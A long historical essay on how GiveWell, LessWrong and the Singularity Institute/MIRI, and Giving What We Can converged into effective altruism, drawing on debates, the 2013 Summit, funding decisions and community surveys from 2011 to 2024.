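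Muehlhauser replied that the case for the work did not depend on a sudden jump. He argued that machines will eventually do most tasks and won't necessarily do what we like, but that research can improve the odds that they will. Because the research may take a long time, he thought people should start now. The Institute also did not want to rely on a single theory, so it wanted to train experts who could judge which research was likely to stay relevant. This fairly answered the charge that the story was too specific, but it made the Institute's work even harder to evaluate, because an outsider can hardly measure whether a group is becoming expert in a technology that does not exist yet.

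### Was it a good organisation?

GiveWell could normally judge a charity by its results. The Institute had no results of the usual kind, so Karnofsky looked at its people and how they worked. He found few publications and few impressive endorsements. The staff seemed to spend more time on LessWrong and rationality training than on AI. In 2009, a thief had taken $118,803, more than a fifth of that year's budget.

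It also bothered him that many staff and supporters believed they were unusually rational. He had read most of Yudkowsky's essays on rationality and enjoyed them, but he didn't think they showed that Yudkowsky was rational, just as enjoyable essays about basketball don't show that their author can play. He expected such rational people to have achieved more, such as building successful businesses or winning major prizes. He worried that they explained away disagreement by assuming that other people reasoned badly.

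Muehlhauser conceded that before September 2011 the Institute had no strategic plan, no proper donor database and very little management of staff or projects. Much of what it lacked was covered in a beginner's guide to running non-profits. When he became director and telephoned the Institute's advisers, most of them told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. One colleague pointed out that the improvements had cost money. Muehlhauser answered that money had not been the barrier to many of them, and blamed "a gap in general rationality". He admitted that he and his colleagues had often overestimated how rational they were, but he did not accept that wealth and prizes were the right test of rationality.

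He explained that the Institute had spent its time on LessWrong and similar projects because, until recently, too few people cared about AI risk to fund or staff a research team. He thought its donors should now pay for further improvements. Karnofsky advised people who cared about existential risk to put their money in a fund and wait for better organisations, partly because he expected this to push the Institute to improve.

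Some supporters had told him that the Institute deserved money even if its arguments were weak and its staff mediocre, because even a tiny chance of saving humanity was worth so much. He rejected this as a case of Pascal's mugging, and noted that Yudkowsky and Michael Vassar, another leader there, rejected it too. Muehlhauser confirmed that the Institute did not consider the probability of a large impact to be tiny. The leaders on both sides therefore agreed that a tiny chance of saving humanity was not a good enough reason to give money. They disagreed about how likely the Institute was to succeed, and about whether reasoning could establish this without experiments or a track record.

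### From critic to funder

Karnofsky had written in 2012 that reducing the risk of global catastrophes was a promising cause, and he continued to question the Institute after it became MIRI. In October 2013, according to Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he wanted to know what each person there was doing. In January 2014 he told Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser that he thought global catastrophic risks were a better focus than existential risks alone. Open Philanthropy's *conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (2014) records that he distrusted a sharp distinction between the two. The distinction was essential to any donor who, like Bostrom, cared most about the lives that extinction would prevent.

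By 2016 Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy, which had grown out of a GiveWell project open to causes of any kind. That year he described how his views had changed (Karnofsky 2016). He now took the risks from advanced AI much more seriously, thought more highly of the ideas and people around effective altruism, and put less weight on measurable results and quick feedback when judging an idea. He recalled that most of the MIRI supporters he had met relied mainly on the argument that even an infinitesimal chance of success would make MIRI the best charity, and that for some time he had thought Pascal's mugging was his main disagreement with them.

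In 2016 Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MIRI, $500,000 for general support. It publicly stated strong reservations about the MIRI research its advisers had reviewed, but made the grant partly because it was unsure of its own assessment and thought MIRI had helped draw attention to AI safety. In 2017 it committed a further $3.75 million over three years, only after an outside machine learning researcher had praised one of MIRI's papers. Karnofsky had changed his mind about AI safety more than about MIRI.

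GiveWell continued to use expected value when choosing among programmes such as bednets. It later explained the idea on its blog with a raffle ticket that has an expected value of $20, although the buyer will win either a $10,000 car or nothing, and then applied it to its funding decisions. GiveWell uses such estimates to compare programmes that treat different conditions in different places, including some it knows much less about than others.

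## How did the groups become linked?

People in the three groups had been reading one another's work for at least seven years when Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MIRI in 2016. Ideas about charity spread between the forums first, and then people began moving between them. Most of the large gifts from one group's donors to another group's organisations came later.

### How LessWrong heard of GiveWell

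Ord and MacAskill gave a keynote on the movement's history at EA Global in 2016. Ord said he was the one who told people on LessWrong about GiveWell, and called the result "a marriage made in heaven" for those who wanted to take a quantitative approach to charity.

He was probably one of several. A reader of Kaufman's history mentions a comment from early 2009 in which Anna Salamon explained GiveWell to Yudkowsky. Karnofsky, who called himself a frequent LessWrong reader, attributed GiveWell's high profile on the site to Salamon, Michael Vassar, Carl Shulman, the blogger Razib and the user multifoliaterose. Salamon, Vassar and Shulman all worked with the Singularity Institute. LessWrong readers therefore learned about GiveWell partly from people whose main worry was AI, although GiveWell had never recommended a charity that worked on it.

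Ideas also went the other way. In April 2009 Yudkowsky advised donors to make one gift for the good feelings and another to do the most good, instead of looking for a charity that offered both. Within days Tomasik (2009) started a thread about this advice on Felicifia, *Yudkowsky on "Purchase Fuzzies and Utilons Separately"*. Tomasik thought that utilitarians ought in theory to maximise the expected value of their donations, but that people with "tribal motivations and finite empathy" might not manage it with every cent. MacAskill also used Felicifia, according to the EA Forum, as did Sam Bankman-Fried, who later founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

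Ord introduced MacAskill to existential risk when they first met, in an Oxford graveyard in the spring of 2009. They talked for five hours about intestinal worms, the harm that different meats do to animals, and Ord's plan for Giving What We Can, and MacAskill dropped his other projects to help. When Ord said he was also concerned about existential risk, MacAskill thought he was "literally insane". They could still found Giving What We Can together six months later because it dealt only with poverty.

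### The efficient charity contest

In late 2010 Roko Mijic, a LessWrong user, was arguing with a friend who was thinking of leaving management consultancy for eco-tourism to make the world a better place. Mijic wanted to send the friend an article on how to do good efficiently but couldn't find one, so he asked LessWrong's users to write it. Another user offered a $100 prize. Entries had to introduce the idea to a fairly bright newcomer without jargon.

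The announcement, *100 for the best article on efficient charty*, splits the prize evenly between Scott Alexander and Jonah Sinick, who posted as multifoliaterose, although Kaufman writes that Alexander won. Alexander had entered from a throwaway account to keep the judging unbiased. The judge asked both winners to spend the money on something selfish, such as ice cream, because prizes stop motivating people if winners are expected to give them away.

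In *Efficient Charity*, Alexander (2010) asked readers to imagine buying gear for an Arctic expedition on a small budget. Nobody would buy a pretty scarf if it meant going without a warm coat. Yet 11,000 British donors had given £550,000 to keep a Turner painting in a museum, and Alexander estimated that the same money spent on sanitation in African villages would have saved about 1,200 lives, or one for every £460. He applied the same reasoning to time. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could work for an hour instead of picking up litter, and pay a hundred people $10 each to do it.

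The essay refers readers to GiveWell and never mentions AI. A rationalist wrote it for a rationalist site, but someone who thought the Singularity Institute was a waste of money could agree with all of it. In the other winning entry, *Efficient Charity* (2010), Sinick disclosed that he had volunteered for GiveWell and called it heart-breaking that people's generosity had so little connection with its results.

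When Alexander reposted his essay on LessWrong, Karnofsky thanked him there and replied to a commenter who had brought up GiveWell's old "astroturfing" scandal, in which it had promoted itself online while posing as a disinterested member of the public. Karnofsky apologised and said that in 2009 GiveWell had tracked about $1 million in donations to its top charities as a result of its research, and had spent under $300,000 on its own operations. The commenter gave him the benefit of the doubt.

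Effective altruists later adopted Alexander's essay as an introduction to their own movement. They republished it on their main website in September 2013, and the *EA Handbook* collected it with essays by Singer, Shulman, Muehlhauser and GiveWell's staff.

### Jonah Sinick's route

Sinick had friends in several of these groups before he joined any of them. In high school he met Dario Amodei, who introduced him to utilitarianism. A college friend, Brian Tomasik, told him about GiveWell in 2007, but its website had so little on it then that he soon forgot about the organization. Amodei mentioned GiveWell again in 2009, and this time Sinick was impressed. He had come to believe that nobody could reason their way to a confident view about how to improve the world, but GiveWell's founders seemed to be doing it. In June 2010, Amodei wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog about how he had chosen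 a charity.

From 2008, several people recommended Overcoming Bias and LessWrong to Sinick, but he was more interested in number theory. He started reading LessWrong in 2010, after Tomasik sent him some of Alexander's posts on utilitarianism. Through the site he met many of the effective altruists he most admired, and in 2012 he became a research analyst at GiveWell. There he decided that he had been relying too much on a few strong arguments and should look for many weaker, independent ones. This was close to Karnofsky's position in his dispute with the Singularity Institute, and Sinick later explained his new view to LessWrong's readers.

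The Oxford organisations also turned to LessWrong, in their case to raise money. In *Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours, and Meta-Charity*, they told its users that volunteers had put $170,000 worth of time into Giving What We Can and had moved ten times that amount, $1.7 million, to recommended charities. They also said that 80,000 Hours directed people towards work on poverty, animal welfare and existential risk. A LessWrong donor who cared only about AI could see a reason to support 80,000 Hours, but little reason to support Giving What We Can.

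### A week in one house

Many of these people met at the Effective Altruism Summit in the San Francisco Bay Area, which ran from 30 June to 6 July 2013 according to the *Timeline of effective altruism*. Leverage Research organised the summit. Geoff Anders had founded the group to work on psychology and on improving the world. A later review, *Leverage Research*, puts the group's spending between 2012 and 2016 at $2.02 million.

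Morgan, in *Effective Altruism Summit*, described sharing a house with 75 other effective altruists. (Another report says that 60 people took part.) On the first day eight organisations introduced themselves:

- Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours and The Life You Can Save, a charity named after Singer's book on poverty;
- Effective Animal Activism, later Animal Charity Evaluators;
- MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran workshops on reasoning;
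- Leverage and The High Impact Network, its network of student groups.

GiveWell also attended, and Karnofsky gave a talk about its work. The other keynote speakers were Singer, Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel, a billionaire investor. Morgan noted that Thiel had funded some of the groups at the Summit. According to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, Thiel and Tallinn had both spoken at the Singularity Institute's own conference in 2011, so the AI strand had donors as well as staff at the meeting.

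The speakers' recommendations differed. Singer said that one charity of proven effectiveness was enough for his drowning child argument to apply, and Morgan thought GiveWell had found one in the Against Malaria Foundation. Thiel argued that the world would gain more from inventing new technologies than from spreading existing ones. Handing out bednets, as the foundation does, spreads an existing technology. Morgan asked him why technological progress was good at all, since it had also led to factory farming. Thiel replied that more of it would benefit everyone, including people in poor countries.

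CFAR ran the training on three of the days. Attendees practised treating their future selves as colleagues whom they shouldn't burden with unpleasant jobs, and went to a shopping mall to get used to approaching strangers. In a post for The Life You Can Save, Morgan reported meeting many people who had first become interested in effective altruism through LessWrong.

Six months later, Yudkowsky told Karnofsky that most of what he knew about Karnofsky's opinions on existential risk came from the Summit. Open Philanthropy's transcript of that conversation shows that he had learned little there. Yudkowsky offered to take an "ideological Turing test", which means stating an opponent's view well enough that the opponent's side would accept it. Karnofsky thought Yudkowsky would probably fail, and Yudkowsky agreed. Muehlhauser then said that Karnofsky's team had been investigating risks that "knowably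 don't matter", given where most of the value in the future lies. The leaders of GiveWell and MIRI were on friendly terms and had spoken at or attended the same events, but they still had to explain to each other what they were trying to prevent.

### Four focus areas

Two days after the Summit, Muehlhauser posted *Four focus areas of effective altruism* under the name lukeprog (2013), in which he tried to describe what the participants had in common. He wrote that effective altruists tend to care about people equally wherever they live, to judge causes by their consequences, and to want to do as much good as possible. They also tend to think scientifically and quantitatively, and to be willing to make large changes in their own lives. He left open which consequences ultimately matter, whether happiness, health, justice, fairness or something else.

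He then listed four areas in rough order of size and visibility: poverty reduction, "meta" effective altruism, the long-term future and animal suffering. Meta work helps effective altruists choose causes, become more capable and recruit others. He put CFAR in this category because he considered it deeply embedded in the community, although officially it just taught people to reason. He knew of only one organisation in the animal category.

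Muehlhauser left out environmentalism, which is larger than his four causes combined. He explained that he knew of few effective altruists who had studied the other areas and still chosen the environment, and that the people he listed had influenced one another and explicitly considered all four causes. On this account, membership depended partly on having taken part in the group's discussions. One commenter objected that he should decide whether he was describing what effective altruists did or what they ought to do, and proposed voting reform as a cheap improvement they had overlooked.

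A longer argument was about the word "therefore". Muehlhauser had written that many effective altruists value future people about as much as present ones, and "therefore" think that nearly all potential value lies in the astronomical numbers of people who could live later. A commenter pointed out that the second claim doesn't follow, since someone can care equally about future people without wanting to create more of them. Muehlhauser deleted the word, but the commenter thought the sentence still implied that one claim followed from the other. Muehlhauser did not want to say more because a longer passage would stand out too much in a post aimed at newcomers.

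Beckstead replied that both sides could still accept the main conclusion of his thesis. Other views were harder to reconcile. One commenter noted that even Tomasik expected 2 to 50 times as much happiness as suffering in the future, if people traded one for the other at ordinary rates. Tomasik answered that those rates were insane, because they would let a few days or weeks of good life make up for a minute of medieval torture. At his own rate, he said, the future would almost certainly contain more bad than good.

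The post is better evidence that the groups had formed a coalition than that they agreed. Muehlhauser found habits of mind that everyone at the Summit could recognise, but he also asked people in different areas to "go out of their way" to cooperate, and Singer had told the same people to avoid infighting, though people who want the same things seldom need such advice. The Summit didn't settle their priorities either, since Peter Hurford, another effective altruist, published three sceptical posts about existential risk on LessWrong that July and August.

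The coalition did change several members' minds. Kaufman recalls that many people at first accepted that future lives matter but saw no good way to help them, and later decided that there were ways. In 2023 Muehlhauser cited the Summit to argue that effective altruists had not suddenly pivoted to the long-term future, because all four areas had been major themes from early on. Another commenter replied that nobody denied this, and that critics were worried about one of the four becoming dominant. Both points are consistent with the 2013 list, in which poverty came first.

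### *Superintelligence* and the money for AI safety

MacAskill heard the argument for AI safety earlier than most people, in five-hour seminars at the Future of Humanity Institute on the material that became Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). The book is about how machines far more intelligent than people could arise and why they might be impossible to control. MacAskill decided he would do more good by building a movement than by being one more seminar participant. He would have guessed the book might sell 1,000 or 2,000 copies, but it sold 200,000. He still thinks his choice was right, but says he underestimated the book's impact by a factor of perhaps a hundred.

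The EA Forum's history credits *Superintelligence* with getting many effective altruists interested in AI safety. An Oxford philosopher wrote the book and a university press published it, so people could take up the subject without first reading several hundred of Yudkowsky's posts.

The book also helped the subject spread beyond all three groups. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tallinn had co-founded the year before, brought AI researchers from universities and companies to Puerto Rico to discuss safety with people such as Bostrom. Elon Musk then gave the institute $10 million for research grants, and Open Philanthropy added about $1.2 million later that year. Much of this money went to academics who had no connection with LessWrong or Giving What We Can.

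Musk spoke that summer at EA Global, the successor to the Summit, which had fitted into a house two years earlier. According to Anders in *All of Geoff_Anders's Comments + Replies*, Leverage ran a second Summit in 2014, then handed the series to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which renamed it. HuffPost reported that over 400 people attended the Google event, out of more than 800 applicants. The organisers expected about 300 more at a meeting in Oxford and 100 in Melbourne.

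The largest donors started in different groups. Thiel and Tallinn supported the Singularity Institute before effective altruism had a name. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, began working with GiveWell in 2011, and the two organizations named their joint project Open Philanthropy in 2014. It became independent in 2017 and is now called Coefficient Giving. Through Open Philanthropy, donors who had started with GiveWell funded people working on AI.

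At first the funders gave AI safety very little compared with poverty. In the 2016 keynote, MacAskill announced that GiveWell was moving more than $100 million a year to its top charities, which he estimated had saved at least 10,000 lives. Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $500,000 that year, about one two-hundredth as much. The comparison doesn't fully capture any funder's priorities, because Good Ventures did not supply all of GiveWell's $100 million and MIRI was not the only AI safety organisation. But it does show that a funder could support both causes without treating them as equally promising. Because Open Philanthropy was open to any cause, its grants to two organisations are weak evidence that those organisations agreed.

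### How much does effective altruism owe the rationalists?

By the 2020s some effective altruists wanted less to do with the rationalists. In 2024 a writer on the EA Forum complained that Good Ventures had stopped funding rationality projects and that more people were calling for the movement to distance itself from the rationalists. The writer wanted them to distinguish the rationalist community around Berkeley, with its jargon and customs, from the practice of reasoning well, which effective altruists had largely learned from that community and would have to teach themselves if they left it.

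One reader, who had joined the movement in Sydney around 2014, replied that rationalism had played no part in its early days. The reader came from scientific scepticism, a tradition of debunking paranormal claims, and thought it a more natural basis for effective altruism. Another user called this "clearly wrong" and said that rationalists were a core part of the movement's founding, though less so in Britain. The first reader then explained that effective altruists in Sydney had held joint events with the local LessWrong group, the transhumanists and the Science Party "just to get the numbers up", and that the rationalists had contributed about as much as the transhumanists.

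This may well be accurate about Sydney, but by 2014 the first Summit had already taken place and LessWrong's essay contest was more than three years old. MacAskill, who had no need to flatter the rationalists, has described effective altruism as the meeting of three movements: GiveWell, LessWrong and Giving What We Can. An organiser announced the second Summit on LessWrong in *Effective Altruism Summit 2014* (2014), writing that rationality and existential risk were part of the movement "more than ever". The organiser was recruiting on a rationalist site and so had a reason to say this, but the phrase also suggests that both had once been less central.

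The rationalists' influence on Giving What We Can is harder to find. MacAskill recalls Ord arguing with people on LessWrong about whether global health was the right priority, and answering that his group was at least doing something. The early pledgers could have given a tenth of their income to the same charities if LessWrong had never existed. The rationalists' influence is much clearer in the effective altruism movement's essays, its training in probability and its interest in AI, and many of its members arrived through LessWrong.

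Another participant in the 2024 exchange doubted that "influence" was the best word, because both movements may have grown out of an earlier, wider circle that included future members of each. Sinick was friends with Amodei and Tomasik before LessWrong existed, which supports this view.

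## What did members believe, support and give to?

Memories of who influenced whom conflict partly because each comes from one city or one circle of friends. Surveys reach more people. LessWrong's users held their first survey in 2009, and the effective altruists had one by 2014. Anyone who came across these surveys could fill them in, and nobody knew how many rationalists or effective altruists there were, so the people who responded may not have been typical of their groups.

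### LessWrong's readers

LessWrong's *2014 Survey Results* cover 1,503 people. About 35% of them read the site without an account, so the results are better evidence about its readers than about its writers.

When the organisers asked whether respondents identified as effective altruists, 422 said yes, 758 said no and the rest skipped the question. Those who said yes made up 28.1% of everyone who took the survey, or 36% of those who answered the question. Only 191 people, 12.7% of the total, took part in the effective altruism community. The share who identified as effective altruists had hardly changed in a year, although the organisers thought the movement's outreach had been impressive.

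Some questions recurred every year. The table combines the 2014 answers with those from *2011 Survey Results* and the two surveys in between.

| Year | Respondents | Leaned consequentialist | Named unfriendly AI as likeliest catastrophe | Named an engineered pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1,090 | 62.4% | 16.5% | 17.8% |
| 2012 | 1,195 | 62.0% | 13.5% | 23.0% |
| 2013 | 1,636 | 64.1% | 14.2% | 22.8% |
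| 2014 | 1,503 | 60.0% | 16.2% | 20.6% |

AI never ranked first, even though the site's founder had started it partly to find people to work on AI. In 2014, AI was barely ahead of nuclear war, at 15.8%.

In 2012 LessWrong's readers were asked which disaster was most likely to kill over 90% of humanity before 2100, so their answers don't show that they thought pandemics mattered more than AI. One user pointed out that such a disaster need not be an existential risk in Bostrom's sense, because the survivors might recover and settle the galaxy. A person could expect a pandemic and still give only to AI safety, because they believed a hostile AI would leave no survivors.

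After the 2011 survey, one user scored 822 respondents' commitment to the site by how long they had been in the community, how many of Yudkowsky's essays they had read and how many points other users had given them. People with higher scores were more likely to name AI as the most likely catastrophe and more likely to be consequentialists. A single survey can't show whether the community changed people's minds or those who already agreed with it stayed longer.

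In 2014 respondents also rated MIRI from 1 to 5. Agreement with its mission averaged 3.9, but ratings of its effectiveness averaged 3.2. Karnofsky had made a similar distinction between MIRI's mission and its effectiveness in 2012.

The organisers were puzzled that people who agreed with MIRI's mission seemed to think a catastrophe less likely than other respondents did. The question's wording probably explains this. In 2011 it asked for the chance that humanity would reach 2100 *without* a catastrophe killing more than 90% of people, and the median answer was 80%. The median in 2014 was also 80%, which suggests that only the question's label had changed. If so, MIRI's sympathisers were more pessimistic than other respondents.

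### Consequentialists who disagreed about torture

About six in ten LessWrong survey respondents leaned towards consequentialism each year, similar to the 69% of respondents who chose it in the effective altruists' own survey in 2014. But Tomasik and Bostrom could both have chosen consequentialism, even though they disagreed about settling space.

The 2012 LessWrong survey asked respondents about Yudkowsky's choice between torture and dust specks. Although 62% of respondents called themselves consequentialists, only 22.1% chose the torture, as he had. Another 36.8% chose the specks, 19% were unsure, and most of the others skipped the question.

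In 2011, 13.3% of readers surveyed said they did not believe in morality, almost as many as the 13.9% who favoured virtue ethics, which judges acts by the character they express.

### What LessWrong's readers gave

The median respondent in 2014 had given $100 to charity over the year. At least three quarters of those who answered had given nothing to MIRI and CFAR, and the median gift to other charities working on existential risk was $0. About 1,000 people answered each question.

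The average gift to the two organisations was nevertheless $512, or about $517,000 across the 1,011 people who answered. A small minority was therefore funding work that most other readers approved of but didn't give to. Many of the rest had little to give, since 37% of respondents were students and the median income was $30,800.

In the 2013 answers, self-described effective altruists on LessWrong reported giving MIRI and CFAR an average of $800 per person, compared with $53 for other users. There were about twice as many other users, so effective altruists had given almost nine-tenths of the money. A few large gifts could account for much of this, and some donors may have adopted the label because they were already giving to MIRI. Even so, this is evidence that by 2013 rationalists who funded AI safety tended to see it as effective altruism.

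A critic of the movement claimed that the median effective altruist in the LessWrong survey gave nothing to charity. Scott Alexander, who ran the survey, replied that many respondents were young. He said that five years earlier he too would have written enthusiastically about giving and reported $0, but that he now gave about $5,000 a year, a tenth of his salary as a trainee doctor.

The writer Gwern checked both claims in *LWer Effective Altruism donations, 2013–2014*, combining two years of data and removing second-year respondents who said they had taken an earlier survey. The median gift was $100 for effective altruists and $42.50 for everyone else. The critic was therefore wrong about the zero, but the difference was small for a movement that asks people to give a tenth of their income.

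Gwern then used regression, a method for estimating the effect of one factor while holding others constant. In the simplest version, people who identified as effective altruists gave between three and four times as much as others of the same age and income. Each extra year of age was associated with a gift about 10% larger. This supports Alexander's explanation, but only 347 people answered all the necessary questions, and Gwern had limited trust in the estimate.

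There were also hardly any older effective altruists to study. Gwern pointed out that the movement has achieved little if it leads someone to give $60 instead of $20 at age 20, but that person would have given $50,000 at 50 anyway.

### 813 effective altruists

The effective altruists' survey opened in May 2014. *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, by Hurford, Reese and colleagues, analysed the answers of 813 people who said they could, "however loosely", be described as effective altruists. Eleven of them also said they had never heard of effective altruism.

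More respondents had first heard of the movement through LessWrong than through any other source (255, or 31%). Friends came next with 119, followed by Giving What We Can with 82. LessWrong also came top when people listed everything that had helped them get more involved, with 316 mentions to GiveWell's 267.

Respondents could support as many causes as they liked:

| Cause | Supporters | Share of the 813 |
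|---|---|---|
| Poverty | 579 | 71% |
| Charities that promote or improve giving | 422 | 52% |
| Rationality or science | 411 | 51% |
| Research into which causes matter most | 345 | 42% |
| AI risk | 332 | 41% |
| Environmentalism | 317 | 39% |
| Other existential risks | 301 | 37% |
| Animals | 296 | 36% |
| Politics | 291 | 36% |
| Other work on the far future | 233 | 29% |

Hurford and colleagues listed the third item as "rationality", but the questionnaire had offered "improving rationality or science". One reader complained that he strongly favoured open data and cared little for CFAR's kind of training, so we can't count all 411 as supporters of the rationalist project.

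Poverty was the most popular single cause, but the order changes if related causes are combined. In all, 441 people supported at least one of the three far-future options, which included AI. Environmentalism, which Muehlhauser had left off his list of four focus areas the year before, had slightly more supporters than animals, so members evidently supported a wider range of causes than their organisations offered.

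Respondents gave mainly to poverty charities. The Against Malaria Foundation had 211 donors, and GiveWell's two other recommended charities had 114 and 101. MIRI came fourth with 77 donors and CFAR sixth with 45. Vegan Outreach, the most popular animal charity, had 27.

The median gift in 2013 was $450, and 127 of the 588 people who reported a figure had given nothing. Gifts totaled over $5.23 million, including $2 million from one donor. Among the 362 respondents with incomes above $10,000, the median share of income given was 3.2%, and 84 gave at least the 10% that Giving What We Can asks for. According to a reader who went through the non-donors' answers, most were students, had low incomes, had given substantially before or had promised to give later.

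A third of respondents were vegetarian or vegan, compared with just under 10% on LessWrong that year. Vegans were much more likely to support work on animals (76%) than people who ate meat without trying to cut down (8%). But about half of the vegetarians did not list animals among their causes. People can avoid meat for their health or the climate, or think it wrong to eat animals without thinking that animal charities are the best use of money.

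### Recruits from LessWrong and from Facebook

Hurford and colleagues recorded which link people had followed to the survey, so they could compare effective altruists who came from LessWrong with those who came from the movement's Facebook group.

| | From LessWrong (288) | From Facebook (165) |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | 76.0% | 77.2% |
| Vegetarian or vegan | 21.2% | 35.2% |
| Supported poverty work | 65.6% | 75.8% |
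| Supported existential risk work | 45.5% | 40.0% |
| Median income, excluding students | $50,000 | $29,400 |
| Median gift, excluding students | $1,000 | $905 |

The difference in diet is large and unlikely to be due to chance. The difference on existential risk is harder to interpret because the report contradicts itself. Its table marks the difference as highly significant (p < 0.001), but the text below the table says that people from LessWrong were not significantly more likely to support this work, and calls the result surprising. Earlier, the report says that they were more likely to support it, "no surprise there".

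Their test covered everyone who took the survey, including people who came by other routes, so the asterisks may reflect a difference elsewhere. In a comparison of only the two groups in the table, a gap of 5.5 percentage points would arise by chance about one time in four. The survey is therefore not good evidence that effective altruists from LessWrong cared more about existential risk than those from Facebook.

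The two groups also overlapped. Only 45% of the people who followed LessWrong's link said they had found the survey there, and the figure for Facebook was 22%, so the authors inferred that many people used both sites. Everybody in the table had already said they were an effective altruist, so the comparison leaves out most of LessWrong's readers, who had not.

### Who was missing

Gregory Lewis, who had given the survey team feedback, thought most of their results were uninterpretable. He compared the survey to a study of Christians in Oxford in which a researcher asks churches to publicise a questionnaire. The Catholic priest mentions it in a sermon, the Anglican secretary promises a line in the newsletter and the evangelical pastor declines. The researcher then wrongly concludes that Oxford's Christians are overwhelmingly Catholic.

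LessWrong publicised the survey on its main page, and the organisers also sent it to the mailing lists of MIRI, Leverage and CFAR's alumni. GiveWell and the Centre for Effective Altruism did not send it to their supporters, partly because the organisers had planned poorly. Giving What We Can had 644 members by that November, some of them students on a smaller pledge, but only 84 respondents reported giving a tenth of their income or more. Lewis thought the survey might have over-represented LessWrong's readers by only 5 or 10%, but would not have been very surprised by a factor of three. A larger sample recruited the same way would have had the same bias.

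How much this matters depends on the question. If each person who came from LessWrong is counted as a third of a person, using Lewis's factor of three, support for poverty work among respondents who came from LessWrong, the Facebook group or the organisers' own contacts rises from 70% to 72%, and support for existential risk work falls from 41% to 39%. The figures change little because the three groups gave similar answers. The finding that 31% had first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong is much more vulnerable to how respondents were recruited, since a person who found the survey there is far more likely to have found the movement there.

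Reweighting also can't show what people who never saw the survey thought. If Giving What We Can's members were less interested in AI than everyone the organisers reached, no adjustment to the answers would reveal it.

The 2013 LessWrong survey and the 2014 survey of effective altruists both reached self-described effective altruists on LessWrong, so comparing them provides another check on the data. The results should have been similar, but the median gift among non-students was $50 in the first survey and $1,000 in the second.

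In their defence, the authors pointed out that LessWrong had come second in 80,000 Hours' survey of its own members among the places where people first heard of effective altruism. This makes it unlikely that LessWrong's importance was purely an artefact, though its exact share remains unknown. Lewis accepted that the counts could serve as lower bounds. If so, at least 332 self-described effective altruists supported work on AI risk in 2014, and at least 77 had given money to MIRI the year before.

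### How priorities moved

From 2015 the EA Survey asked people to rate each cause from no resources to "top priority", instead of ticking the ones they supported. Global health and poverty were clearly ahead that year. By 2022 poverty and AI risk had the two highest ratings, with biosecurity close behind, according to that year's *EA Survey* analysis.

The newest full survey is from 2024, and its invitation, *Please Take the EA Survey 2024*, again welcomed anyone engaged with the community, "however loosely". Pedersen and Moss (2025) analysed about 1,850 responses in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*. AI risk and global health were now level, and about 70% of respondents gave each of them one of the top two ratings. AI was a top priority for 35%, global health for 30%, animal welfare for 21% and biosecurity for 15%. Rethink Priorities reports in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism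 community members prioritize?* that only AI risk and animal welfare have risen steadily since the surveys began.

In Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization*, 42% of respondents said they had switched their main cause since joining. Of these, 57% had moved away from global poverty and 54% had moved towards the long-term future or catastrophic risks. About a quarter of all respondents had therefore stopped putting poverty first. This supports Kaufman's recollection that people came to favour the far future after joining, and it counts against the idea that newcomers from the rationalist blogs simply outnumbered everyone else.

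The 2024 respondents also said how they would divide the movement's resources between broad areas, and the more engaged members favoured longtermist causes more. Self-described highly engaged respondents allocated an average of 38.9% to longtermist causes and 29.6% to helping people in the near term, while less engaged respondents allocated 29.7% and 45.8%. An outsider who meets the staff of effective altruist organisations will therefore get a different impression from one who meets people who donate and read the occasional article.

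LessWrong's role in recruitment shrank over the same period. By 2024 fewer than one respondent in ten had first heard of effective altruism there, while 17.9% had first heard of it through someone they knew and 15.8% through 80,000 Hours. Some of this decline comes from a change in who takes the survey. In 2014, 288 of the 813 respondents followed LessWrong's link to the survey, but in 2022 only 27 out of more than 3,500 did. Recruitment through LessWrong probably did fall, though, because in the 2024 survey long-standing members were more likely than recent ones to name it.

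The share of respondents who were vegan rose from 16% in 2014 to 25.5% in 2024, when another 20.3% were vegetarian. One would expect the vegan share to have fallen if the movement had become more like LessWrong. On average, the 2024 respondents somewhat agreed that there is more than a 10% chance that ants can have experiences such as pain, whereas Yudkowsky doubts that chickens can have such experiences.

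The number of respondents fell by around 40% between 2022 and 2024, after the collapse of FTX and other scandals. If people who cared most about poverty were more likely to leave, the averages could have shifted without anyone changing their mind.

### Lukewarm or divided?

In 2024 AE Studio, a technology company, surveyed effective altruists and alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. The roughly 250 effective altruists in the sample each spent more than five hours a week on a particular cause. They rated global health and animal welfare as more promising than AI risk. About 30% agreed that the movement's shift towards longtermist causes had been good, and about 35% disagreed. Only about a quarter thought these causes should be the movement's main focus, and about 45% thought they should not. Respondents had predicted that the community would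 be much more enthusiastic. AE Studio concluded that effective altruists were lukewarm about longtermism.

An analyst of the EA Survey disputed this conclusion. The EA Survey reached more than 500 employees of effective altruist organisations and more than 800 people working directly on a cause, and both groups rated AI risk and biosecurity highest. AE Studio had also asked how "promising" each cause was, but a person can call every cause promising, or use the word for a young field that might deserve more money later. Asking how much of a limited budget each cause should get gives better evidence of priorities.

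The analyst thought the community was divided into two camps, one favoring longtermist causes and the other near-term ones. AE Studio replied that its respondents were spread fairly evenly around the middle, without two peaks, and that it had asked different people different questions. Both accounts may be right about their own samples. The EA Survey deserves more weight on what active members want to fund, because it surveyed more of them and asked about resources.

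In the 2024 EA Survey, people rated how much they agreed that our effect on "the very long-term future" is the most important consideration in doing good. The average was neutral, but Pedersen and Moss found that one group tended to agree and another tended to disagree. Effective altruists were still divided, a decade after Muehlhauser's list, on the question that had divided Bostrom and GiveWell.

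### What a priority reveals about values

Agreement with that statement fell very slightly between 2022 and 2024, while support for work on AI rose. So at least some people seem to have moved towards AI without becoming longtermists. A commenter on the survey suggested this was because many effective altruists expect dangerous AI within ten years, soon enough to threaten people alive today.

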